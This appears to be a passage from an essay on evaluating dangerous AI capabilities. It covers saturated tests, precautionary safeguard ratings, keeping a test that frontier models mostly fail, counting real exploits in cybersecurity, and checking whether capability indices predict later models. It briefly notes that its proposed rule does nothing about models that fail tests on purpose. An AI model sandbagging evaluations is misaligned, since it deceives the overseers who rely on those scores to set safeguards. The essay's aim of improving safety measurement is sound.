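The simplest precaution is to assume the worst. Since 2013, Japan's tsunami forecasters have assumed the largest earthquake they expect in an area whenever their quick magnitude estimate may be too low. Anthropic and OpenAI did something similar when they applied the safeguards for a capability level they couldn't rule out. This is sound because a saturated test gives no reason to think a model is just past the test's ceiling rather than far past it.

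The Japanese rule works partly because better data arrive within about 15 minutes. An AI developer may wait months for a better test. Every new model is at least as capable as the last, so all of them get the precautionary rating in the meantime. The rating then no longer distinguishes between models, and the company comes under growing pressure to loosen the safeguards attached to it. Assuming the worst is therefore a poor rule to follow for several years, although it works well for a few months.

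It would be better for developers to replace a test before models can pass all of it. The European Code of Practice requires a tier that no model has reached, and developers could likewise always keep a test that their best model mostly fails. For a test with 20 tasks, the limit could be five passes. A developer whose model passed a sixth could no longer cite that test as evidence that the model was below the threshold, and would have to produce a harder test or apply the higher safeguards. Outsiders could easily check this rule, and it would give the developer a reason to pay for the next test early.

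Under this rule, a developer could write tasks that are hard for irrelevant reasons, such as puzzles about obscure file formats, and cite a model's failures on them as reassurance. Outside experts would have to confirm that the tasks represent the danger in question. The rule also does nothing about models that fail on purpose.

For some dangers, there is a better measure than a test score. In cybersecurity, a company can count how many real flaws a model turns into working attacks, and GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol already differ widely on that count. The count measures the danger itself and can keep rising as long as flaws remain. Biology has no equivalent, because nobody can ethically test how many working pathogens a model can help make. Researchers can only run trials on harmless substitutes or ask experts to judge a model's plans, as METR's staff judged the evaluations that models wrote.

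### Predicting the next model

Seismologists came to trust moment magnitude because it agreed with the older scales where those worked, and because different ways of estimating an earthquake's moment gave similar results. AI researchers could apply both checks to their own measures. They could split the existing benchmarks into two sets with no tests in common, build an index from each, and see whether the strongest models have the same position on both. If the two indices agreed in the middle and diverged at the top, the top scores would reflect the choice of tests more than the models' abilities.

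Prediction is the harder check. Ho and colleagues fitted their link with time horizons to about 60 percent of the models and checked it on the rest, but they chose the models at random, so most of the predictions fell within the range they had already seen. A stricter test would predict the dangerous abilities of later, stronger models using only models released before a certain date. Researchers could make a first attempt with the existing results of GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra on Irregular's hacking challenges. They could fit an index to everything published before Astra, add the earlier models' results on those challenges, and see whether it predicts how many Astra solved.

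One success would not prove much, since Astra might have been an easy case. If predictions like this held for several models in a row, in biology as well as hacking, developers would have good reason to define levels on the index above anything yet observed. If abilities kept appearing much earlier than the index predicted, it would still be useful for ranking models, but nobody should use it to decide that the next one is safe. Developers could start now by publishing the scores they expect each new model to get on their most dangerous tasks before they test it.
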